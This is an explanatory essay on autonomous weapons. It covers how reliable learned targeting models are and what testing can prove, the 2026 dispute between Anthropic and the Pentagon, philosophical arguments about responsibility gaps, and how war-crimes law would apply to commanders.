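A model works best on data similar to its training data, and training data that represent war are hard to collect. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) concludes that autonomous systems may perform worse in real use than in development or testing. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* gives the example of a weapon trained on images of Russian uniforms that is less reliable against Chinese ones. It also reports Holland Michel's warning that a speck of dust on a sensor, in a particular light, might cause an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one. A deployer can limit this problem through context control, by keeping the weapon to the terrain and season in which engineers trained and tested it, and by keeping missions short so that conditions have less time to change. But geographic limits do not keep dust off a sensor,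 and the deployer may not know which conditions affect the model.

A model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose most of the training images of tanks show mud and most of the images of buses show tarmac. A model could score well by responding to the mud, then classify a bus on a muddy farm track as a tank. Context control does not fix this flaw and may hide it, because the weapon will seem to work as long as its user sends it only to places where tanks are in mud and buses are on tarmac.

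*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a condition for knowledge that helps to identify such flaws. Robert Nozick held that a person's belief must "track" the facts, so that if the facts were different, the belief would be too. The model that responds to mud fails this condition, because it would have answered "tank" even if the object had been a bus. Engineers can test for this by showing the model buses in mud and tanks on tarmac, but they first have to suspect that it is responding to the mud.

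Enemies will look for such weaknesses on purpose. Unlike pedestrians near a self-driving car, soldiers work hard to fool the sensors that search for them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to a model's input may cause chaotic changes in its output, which an enemy could exploit. Context control doesn't stop deception, but it can limit the consequences. For example, an enemy can't trick a munition confined to the open sea into hitting a school. Deception also makes error rates less informative, because an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it again.

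Some models continue to learn during a mission. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that such weapons could adapt in ways their designers did not anticipate. It cites "grokking" as an example, but that term usually refers to a model that suddenly begins to perform well on new data late in training, not to a change after deployment. Switching learning off removes this source of unpredictability, but the model then can't adjust to conditions that differ from its training. If engineers update it between missions, earlier test results no longer describe the weapon in use.

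Weapons that work as intended alone may not do so together. Spazian and colleagues describe hidden interactions, among a weapon's components and between systems, that can create feedback loops. For example, one drone might classify another's sudden turn as a sign of attack and turn sharply itself, causing a third to do the same. Spazian and colleagues consider such effects more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. Using one weapon at a time prevents interactions among friendly weapons, but it gives up the advantage of a swarm and cannot prevent interactions with the enemy's systems. Backup components may not solve the problem, because they can make a system more complex.

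Copies of the same model share its errors. They normally give the same answer to the same sensor data, so a hundred munitions with that model may all mistake the same kind of truck for a military vehicle. A hundred soldiers would probably make more varied mistakes, although a bad briefing could mislead them all. Even if each munition can attack only twice, the hundred could make 200 wrongful attacks. To limit the harm, the deployer has to cap the whole force's total attacks, or launch a few munitions at a time and check the results before sending more.

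In UNIDIR's announcement of *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel said that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Engineers can anticipate some failures, such as those caused by dust or camouflage, but no list of possible failures will be complete. When a weapon recognises its targets with a learned model, physical limits such as a small warhead are therefore more valuable than limits that depend on the model. Restricting the weapon to tanks, for example, is only as effective as the model's ability to recognise tanks.

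### What tests can prove

Testers can estimate an error rate without understanding how a model works. Suppose that a weapon has a probability *p* of wrongly attacking in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a wrongful attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95% upper bound on the error rate, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

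(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon makes no errors in 600 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 0.5%. A weapon with a higher rate would have been unlikely to complete all 600 trials without an error. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

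An error rate that sounds low may still be too high on a busy road. The last column of this table assumes that the true rate equals the upper bound and that the weapon examines 200 civilian vehicles.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | Above 99.9% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1% |

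A single failure in 600 trials would raise the upper bound from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose that testers run the 600 trials over ten days, and that the model fails only in a kind of haze that occurs on one day in fifty. There is an 82% chance that the haze occurs on none of the ten days and the testers record no failures. For a 95% chance of encountering the haze at least once, they would need to test on about 150 days, however many trials they ran each day.

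The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the tests. A munition with a 5% error rate on the test range would have practically no chance of passing 600 trials without an error, but one that passed them all could still have a 5% error rate on a road with different vehicles, light or dust. Simulations make it easier to run more trials, but their results depend on how closely the simulation resembles the real world.

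*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* states that nobody can test such systems exhaustively and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee their behaviour. It recommends extensive testing across many scenarios, including rare cases and attempts to deceive the system. Such testing can expose weaknesses and help a deployer choose limits, but it can't guarantee how a system will behave in untested conditions.

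US policy on autonomous weapons relies heavily on testing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should end it or seek further human input. This safeguard works only if the weapon can detect the problem, so it would fail if a model classified a bus as a tank with high confidence.

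### Language models and the Anthropic dispute

Much of the recent concern is about large language models, which are general-purpose systems trained on large amounts of text, unlike the narrow models that recognise vehicles or radars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which assesses language models in military decision-making, describes their outputs as inherently unpredictable. The models state falsehoods, repeat misinformation and detect patterns that don't exist, particularly over long exchanges or in new operational conditions, though the paper adds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. This unpredictability is a reason not to let a language model choose targets, but it is not evidence of how often existing weapons fail.

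In 2026 the reliability of such models became part of a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of language models. In 2024 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had begun using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The department wanted the right to put Claude to "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

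In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons today, although such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

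Anthropic's statement contains no test results or error rates, so readers can't tell how unreliable the company thinks the systems are. The warning still carries some weight, because Anthropic was a supplier and stood to lose business by making it. But it concerns frontier AI and does not show that a narrow model for recognising radars is equally unreliable.

In a March 2026 court filing, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department responded partly by denying that it wanted to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". This leaves open how much involvement the department considers necessary. Someone who activates a weapon and then leaves it alone is involved, but the weapon is still an AWS under the department's 2012 definition.

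Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic's two concerns "red herrings", according to Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash*. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports that he also defended using autonomy against an approaching Chinese hypersonic missile. He said defenders might have 90 seconds to respond, and a person might be too slow or unable to identify the missile by eye. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space, against an attacking object.

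His example relies on context control, because the target is military by nature and no civilians are nearby. The example supports autonomy in missile defence much better than a contract for "any lawful use", which could cover places where neither condition holds. It also assumes that the system has correctly identified an incoming missile.

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. A federal judge in California ruled that summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably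 feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeals court based its decision on the government's powers over its suppliers, so the department's victory there is not evidence that the technology is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The majority accepted the department's fear that a supplier might restrict its software, which is a concern about the predictability of the supplier. Amodei was concerned with the predictability of the software itself, which he doubted would work well enough without restrictions.

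### Are soldiers easier to predict?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that soldiers are unpredictable too. Devitt describes how a combatant may mistake a fighter for a civilian, disbelieve good evidence that someone is a civilian, or reach the right conclusion by luck. If commanders may send such fallible people into battle, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

Kandul and colleagues tested part of this comparison in *Human control redressed* (2023). They asked people to predict how well humans and an AI system would perform the same task. The participants predicted the AI's performance less accurately. They underestimated this difference and sometimes overestimated how accurate their predictions were.

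The experiment did not involve weapons, and crews who train with a system for months might do better than its participants. Even so, the overconfidence is worrying. Commanders can set tighter limits on a weapon that is hard to predict, but they have no reason to if they wrongly think they can predict it.

Machines are more predictable than people in some narrow tasks. Conroy (2024) says in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, shows that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviour. (Conroy is Devitt's current surname.) A tired or frightened gunner may well be less consistent.

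Soldiers can also surprise their commanders by showing restraint. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* about a young girl in Afghanistan who herded goats around Scharre's sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not target her, although Scharre thought an autonomous weapon might legally have done so. A commander might not have predicted the team's decision, but few would regret it. Other soldiers have surprised their commanders by killing civilians, so human unpredictability is not always a safeguard.

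These comparisons help an armed force decide whether to use a weapon or a soldier for a particular task. The attacker still has a duty to estimate civilian harm, even if a munition makes no more mistakes than an infantry platoon.

### Would predictable weapons prevent bad outcomes?

Conroy doubts that predictability is the right thing to regulate. In remarks for a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference in October 2024, she argued that focusing on it "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". She said that some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current conflicts were arguably planned meticulously, with humans in the loop, and that the AI was limited and did exactly what people asked of it.

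She also argued that how predictable a weapon must be is probably subjective and depends on the decision-makers and their military objectives. Russia has complained in the CCW talks that the terms are undefined. IHL has no agreed error rate, which supports this point. However, a deployer can still tell that one mission is much more predictable than another, and states can agree on limits such as a maximum duration without precisely defining predictability.

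Conroy's main objection is correct about deliberate harm. A commander who intends to destroy a crowded apartment block will find a predictable weapon more useful than an erratic one. Predictability is meant to prevent harm that the user neither intended nor expected. The rules on distinction and proportionality have to deal with planned attacks on civilians, whatever weapon the attacker uses. The conflicts she mentions also involved limited AI with people in the loop, so we can't infer from them how much accidental harm weapons that choose their own targets would cause.

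A strict demand for predictable behaviour could make some outcomes worse, as in a case from Devitt's 2021 chapter. A child walks into a building after someone has launched a missile at it. A missile that could abort its mission, adjust its payload or change course might save the child, but its user would be less able to say beforehand exactly what it would do.

The best reply is that the user needs to predict the range of possible harm, not every movement of the missile. Designers could let a missile abort and fall in a place its user has already chosen as safe, without letting it select a new target. This would make its exact behaviour less certain but would not add to the things it might attack. If it could also choose another building to strike, the user would have to foresee the consequences of that choice too.

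## Why might nobody be morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does?

If a weapon does something its user could not have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame the user. If nobody else is to blame either, philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame though nobody meets the conditions for it. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines such gaps as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories assign to people and the responsibility that strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. An apparent gap can therefore disappear if someone turns out to be responsible after all, or if the intuition is mistaken.

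### Control, knowledge and what people owe

On most accounts, people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled what they did and knew, or should have known, what might follow. A driver whose steering locks without warning lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle controls the syringe but doesn't know what is in it. Both conditions come in degrees. The nurse's ignorance is a weaker excuse if the liquid was plainly the wrong colour.

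"Responsible" can also mean several things. Suppose a farmer's bull breaks through a sound fence and wrecks a neighbour's greenhouse. The farmer has done nothing wrong, so he does not deserve blame. But he is answerable, meaning that the neighbour can fairly expect him to explain how he kept the bull. Many people would say he also has a duty to compensate the neighbour for the glass. Accountability for an attack requires answerability and the possibility of a sanction, so a government does not hold anyone to account just by sending money to a bereaved family.

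### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, which come with a manual describing what they will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control from the manufacturer, along with responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

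Some accidents with ordinary machines are nobody's fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. He expects learning machines to make such blameless accidents common. Suppose the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned from images of ground it has already crossed, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing.

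His argument has four steps:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives on that basis.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. People who cannot predict a machine's behaviour do not have enough control over it.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator is justly responsible for what it does.

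Most of Matthias's examples are civilian, such as lifts that adapt to traffic in an office tower and a robot pet that learns to gallop and injures a child, though he briefly mentions missile targeting systems. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

### Sparrow on programmers, commanders and machines

Robert Sparrow had already applied a similar argument to war. His paper *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's paper, describes a hypothetical aircraft, directed by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot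 with a war crime.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. He thinks armies owe even their enemies this minimum of respect, and that an army that denies it treats them "like vermin". Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Rules for fighting justly must also apply to someone, and war crimes can't be prosecuted if nobody is responsible for them. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

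He considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. And the more a system learns from experience, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

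The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow grants that the same may be true of an officer who uses an autonomous weapon, if "autonomous" means only that people cannot always predict what it will do. But he has in mind a machine that really chooses its own targets, so that the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. He argues that blaming the commander for such a machine's choices is unfair.

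The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. But blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires a being whose suffering can move us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it proved innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition. If one did, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, because its destruction would matter the way a soldier's death does. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, calls this argument against holding machines responsible the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

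Sparrow compares future autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier can make decisions that no commander fully controls, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow argues that these weapons would likewise be too independent for their commanders to be responsible for what they do, but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. Using them would then be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

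### What victims would lose

While Sparrow asks what armies owe their enemies, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, puts more weight on what victims need after an attack. Punishing a guilty person gives victims the satisfaction of seeing that person condemned, and it may stop them blaming a whole people for what one member did. It also deters others. Human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy, which can include investigation, prosecution and the enforcement of civil judgments.

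Human Rights Watch concludes that people involved with fully autonomous weapons would usually escape criminal liability, and that victims would have little more success in civil courts. A lawsuit would be slow and expensive, and would depend on technical experts. In the United States, the military is immune from suits over its choice of weapons, its combat activities in wartime and its acts abroad, and contractors who follow government specifications have similar protection. Even without these immunities, claimants would struggle to prove a defect in complex software. A scheme that paid victims without proof of fault would avoid this problem, but Human Rights Watch says it would neither punish anyone nor show that justice had been done.

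Much of this applies to any weapon. A family whose house is hit by an ordinary artillery shell faces the same immunities and much the same costs. With an autonomous weapon, it is also difficult to prove what went wrong inside the software, and there may be nobody who intended or foresaw the harm. Human Rights Watch defines fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control, so part of its conclusion follows from the definition. It rejects limited use because it thinks states would be tempted to exceed the limits. It gives the example of cluster munitions, which supporters said could be fired at military targets in empty desert, but which even generally responsible armies went on to use widely in populated areas.

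### Does it matter that nobody foresaw the particular death?

The second and third steps of Matthias's argument depend on unpredictability. A commander who launches a learning munition cannot predict which civilian car it might strike. But, as in the road example, she may still be able to estimate how likely it is to strike one and limit how many it could strike.

Matthias considers statistical prediction only in a footnote, where he argues that knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not help to settle responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for harm that they could foresee only as a risk. A drunk driver does not know whether anyone will be on the crossing, and most drunk drivers get home without hitting anybody. We still blame the one who kills a pedestrian, because the driver knew the danger and had no good reason to impose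 it. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". For weapons it is the main point, because whoever deploys one decides to impose a danger on other people.

*The Start Button Problem*, a 2025 paper on responsibility for what AI systems compute, applies similar reasoning to Sparrow's commander. It argues that she had control because she could have left the weapon switched off, and that she could foresee that a system acting by itself might make mistakes, so we can blame her if it kills the wrong person. Her choice does give her control over whether the attack takes place, but knowing that a weapon might err is not enough for blame, because every weapon might. Blame also depends on how large the risk was, what she knew about it and whether she had good reason to take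 it.

The commander in the invented road example could be in any of these positions after her munition destroys a civilian car:

| What she knew | Example | Is she to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| She knew the risk, and it was not justified | She chose a four-hour mission although twelve minutes would have been enough | Yes |
| She knew the risk, and it was justified | She chose twelve minutes, closed the road as far as she could and had no safer way to stop the column | No, but she must explain her decision |
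| She did not know the risk but could easily have found out | She ignored a report that the tests took place in quite different conditions | Yes, for not finding out |
| She did not know and could not reasonably have found out | The software had a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed | No |

The unforeseen failure itself excuses her only in the last case. Even then, she may have known that tests of learned models miss some flaws. If so, she accepted a risk whose size she could not estimate, and she has to show why that was reasonable. A small warhead and a cap of two attacks would help her do so. A commander who sent out a hundred munitions with no such limits would find the risk much harder to justify.

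One might object that this holds her responsible for taking a risk rather than for a death. Two commanders could take the same unjustified risk, and only one might kill anybody. Philosophers call this moral luck and disagree about whether the one who killed nobody deserves less blame. Either way, both commanders have done wrong and can answer for it, so there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes.

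Sparrow's argument is harder to answer in this way, because he says that autonomy is more than unpredictability. His argument therefore applies only to a machine that makes real choices, with something like beliefs, desires and values of its own. A munition that compares vehicles with a stored profile makes no such choices, even if engineers trained its software on examples. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. If a future weapon did choose for its own reasons, its deployer would still have decided to release it, but her position would be closer to that of someone who sends a child into battle. We blame people who send children to fight, but it is less clear whether we can also blame them for each thing the children do, and Sparrow's claim that nobody is responsible depends on the answer.

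### Other replies

Oimann's survey, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), divides the debate over lethal autonomous weapons into disagreements about whether a responsibility gap exists, whether it is a new moral problem, and whether anyone can solve it.

Michael Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sets out the argument for a responsibility gap in order to reject it. In his article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that it rests on an incoherent picture of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Either the weapon is a tool, and people made the decisions that matter, or it is a true agent and can bear responsibility itself. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair reply, since children make decisions for which they are not fully responsible. Robillard's objection works better against loose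 claims that existing munitions "decide" to kill.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller questions whether the problem is new. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, Heller compares a weapon's accidental killing with a soldier's honest mistake. He argues that nobody commits a war crime in either case, so gaps caused by autonomous weapons should worry us only if they are larger than those armies already accept. This is the right comparison for judging how serious the gap is, but it could count against autonomous weapons. Copies of a model share its errors, so one flaw that is nobody's fault could kill many more people than one soldier's mistake.

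We might also doubt that every death needs someone to blame, as Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites their suggestion that the real issue may be how risk is distributed. If engineers build a bridge to a sound standard and an unprecedented flood destroys it, we don't stop building bridges because nobody is to blame. We ask whether the standard was high enough. The comparison is weaker in war because people who cross the bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a battlefield bear a risk for somebody else's advantage, so they can fairly demand a stricter standard and to be told who set it.

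The philosopher John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He argues that in tragic choices, where every option wrongs or harms someone, letting a machine decide may spare people a heavy moral burden. This idea is more attractive in a hospital with too few beds than in an attack, because a commander who expects to carry the burden of a death has a reason to avoid causing it.

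Champagne and Tonkens give another reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose that a person of high standing could fill the gap by agreeing in advance to accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions.

Some of these disputes are older than autonomous weapons. According to Oimann and Tollon, participants often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is. They identify the central question as whether responsibility or our practices of blame come first. On one view, people are first responsible, and blame should follow that fact. On the other, our practices partly determine who is responsible, so changing them can close a responsibility gap, for instance by making a commander answer for everything a weapon does. On the first view, that change would leave the gap open and punish the commander for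 something she was not responsible for.

### A gap in explanation

Philosophers have since split the responsibility gap into four kinds. A *culpability gap*, the kind Matthias described, arises when nobody deserves blame. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain to others what happened and why, and a *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot explain it to citizens. An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who make or use a system do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm.

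In the road example, the commander may be fully to blame for a reckless mission and still be unable to tell a family why the munition struck their car and not the one behind it. If the munition uses an opaque model, perhaps nobody can explain its classification. Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The commander can tell them who was responsible and why she launched the munition, but there was no human reason for striking that particular car.

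This gap in explanation remains even if deployers are responsible for the risks they take. Better records and more transparent software could narrow it by showing, for example, that the munition responded to the shape of a roof rack, but they would not supply the kind of reason a soldier could give. How much that matters depends on whether the victim's relatives are owed a reason why that person was chosen, or only a reason for launching an attack that might kill someone like that person, which is usually all an artillery crew can give.

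### When the fault is spread among many people

Sometimes nobody is to blame because everyone took proper care. In other cases, many people were a little careless, but no single failing seems serious enough to blame for the result. Ethicists call this second case the "problem of many hands", and it is easily mistaken for the first, especially in large organisations. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes to deal with it through a form of collective responsibility.

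Suppose ten people who build, test, buy and maintain a munition each take a small shortcut, and each shortcut by itself creates a 0.5% chance of a wrongful attack on a given mission. If the shortcuts cause failures independently, the chance that at least one leads to a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. Each person can truthfully say that their own contribution was small, even though the combined risk is about ten times what any one shortcut creates.

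Voting can produce a similar result. Suppose three officers vote on whether a weapon is reliable enough and whether an area is clear of civilians, and they will launch only if each question gets a majority of yes votes. The first officer votes yes on both. The second trusts the weapon but thinks civilians are present, while the third thinks the area is clear but distrusts the weapon. Each question passes by two votes to one, so they launch, although two of the three believe they should not. If the attack kills civilians, the second officer can point out that she warned about them, and the third that he opposed using the weapon.

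*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about group decisions. They show that a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines what the group decides. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people are responsible for different parts of an outcome. The result concerns methods of combining people's judgements, not weapons, but it suggests an advantage in leaving the decision to attack with a single deployer, as long as the deployer can really refuse.

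However, a deployer depends on other people's work. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) examines how AI systems enter decisions about whether to use force, and especially the role of integrators, who fit a system into the organisation that will use it. Responsibility is then spread among developers, integrators and users. For instance, an integrator might connect a reliable model to a sensor that the model's developers never tested. The developers may not know about the change, and the deployer may see only that the system passed its tests.

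Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military AI, treats both opacity and shared decision-making as sources of responsibility gaps. Her paper *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI* (2025) proposes remedies in organisational design, human oversight and technical transparency, according to *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Research on Responsibility* (Werner, 2025), an announcement by the auditing firm where Davidovic is chief ethics officer. She wants armed forces to allocate responsibility more clearly at every stage, from development to post-operation review. In comments published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), she also warns that governing such systems well requires being explicit about why humans should be involved.

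Her remedies work much better when fault is spread across many people than when nobody is at fault. If ten people took shortcuts, an armed force can require each of them to record what they did, and it can appoint someone to judge the combined risk. If everyone took proper care and the weapon failed anyway, clearer duties can only help to establish that nobody was to blame. That matters because an organisation that keeps poor records can easily pass off its carelessness as bad luck.

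Appointing someone to judge the combined risk does not relieve the others of responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with a remark by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US Navy's nuclear fleet, that people who delegate responsibility still have it. The official who approves a munition sees its tests but not the road where it will be used, and the commander who knows that road usually has to take the tests on trust. The official can fairly answer for whether the evidence supported the stated limits, and the commander for whether the mission stayed within them.

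## When could a commander or a programmer be convicted?

A person can be morally to blame for a death without committing a crime. The commander in the road example was at fault if she failed to find out about an obvious risk, but under most war crimes law a court could not convict her for that failure.

War crimes are serious violations of IHL for which a person can be prosecuted. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I lists some of them as grave breaches. States must search for the people responsible and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. The Rome Statute, a treaty in force since 2002, governs the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. National laws add their own definitions, some of which are broader.

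Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wrote in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* in May 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. She added that criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities are scarce for any kind of weapon. Predictions about how a court would apply these rules to an autonomous weapon are therefore based on treaty texts and on cases about snipers, shells and militias.

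### What a prosecutor has to prove

A conviction for an unlawful attack has four requirements, according to Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI report:

- conduct by a human being, connected with an armed conflict;
- a *material element*, meaning the act itself and any circumstances or results that make it criminal;
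- a *mental element*, or mens rea, which is the state of mind that the crime requires;
- a *mode of responsibility*, which is the way in which the person took part.

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can be convicted for committing a crime alone, with others or through another person, for ordering or inducing it, or for assisting it. A deployer who launches a munition at a village commits the crime, and a general who told her to do so has ordered the crime.

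Two crimes in article 8 of the Statute fit a wrongful strike best. One is intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities. The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The Statute makes the second a crime only in wars between states, so the ICC could not try a commander for it if she used the munition against rebels in her own country.

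Additional Protocol I defines the crime of attacking civilians more narrowly than the Rome Statute in one respect, because the attack must cause death or serious injury. The prosecutor therefore has to prove that the attack caused the harm, which may be easy if one munition hit one bus, but is harder if several weapons were firing and nobody can reconstruct what the software did. The Rome Statute does not require this proof, because it makes attacking civilians a crime even if they all survive.

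Criminal law is narrower than the rules on attacks. IHL prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, whereas the Rome Statute requires knowledge that the attack *will* cause it. A commander who expects a 63% chance of striking a civilian vehicle may be launching an unlawful attack, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that she knew the harm would occur. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes it a war crime simply to neglect the precautions in article 57 of the Protocol, such as verifying the target, although Bo and colleagues note that a court could treat such neglect as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

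### Who carries out the attack?

Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, argues that a commander still carries out the attack when software selects the target. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) defines the act in these crimes as directing, making or launching an attack, which the person who uses the weapon does whatever means they choose. She therefore rejects the argument, which a defence lawyer might make, that the software attacked the bus and the commander did not. That the target was a bus and not a tank is a circumstance of the act. A malfunction may explain that circumstance, but it does not make the attack someone else's act, just as a faulty fuse does not make an artillery shell the attacker.

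Gaeta argues that the word "directing" does not help the commander, even though she meant to destroy tanks. The Elements of Crimes, an official text that ICC judges use to interpret the Statute, lists the requirement that the accused directed an attack separately from the requirement that the object of the attack was civilian. Listing them separately would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at".

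The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argues that a machine can itself perform a criminal act. He treats any movement of a robot's arm as an act, even when a person operates the arm by remote control. Gaeta objects that modern criminal law is about human action and will. She also points to a Tesla driver whose car crashed near Los Angeles in 2019 while steering itself, killing two people. A court convicted the driver, and the automation seems to have made no difference, because drivers had to stay alert while using it.

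The comparison with driving is imperfect because some munitions, unlike a car, cannot be stopped once launched. Ordinary criminal law also punishes careless driving that kills, while most war crimes require something worse than carelessness. But Gaeta's view of the act is convincing for existing weapons, which have no purposes of their own. If she is right, the defence has to rest on what the commander knew and intended.

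### Does knowingly taking a risk count as intent?

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets "intent and knowledge" as the general mental element. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This covers a commander who wants to kill civilians and one who is virtually certain that she will. It is much less clear whether it covers a commander who knows only that she might kill them.

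Legal systems have two main concepts for taking such a risk. In common law, a person is *reckless* if they foresee that harm may result and take an unjustified risk of causing it. *Dolus eventualis*, used in civil-law systems such as Germany's, also requires an attitude to the result, usually acceptance or indifference. A commander who foresees that her munition may hit a bus but sincerely trusts that it won't could be reckless without having dolus eventualis. If she thinks "so be it", she may well meet both standards. Lawyers have long disputed exactly how the two concepts differ.

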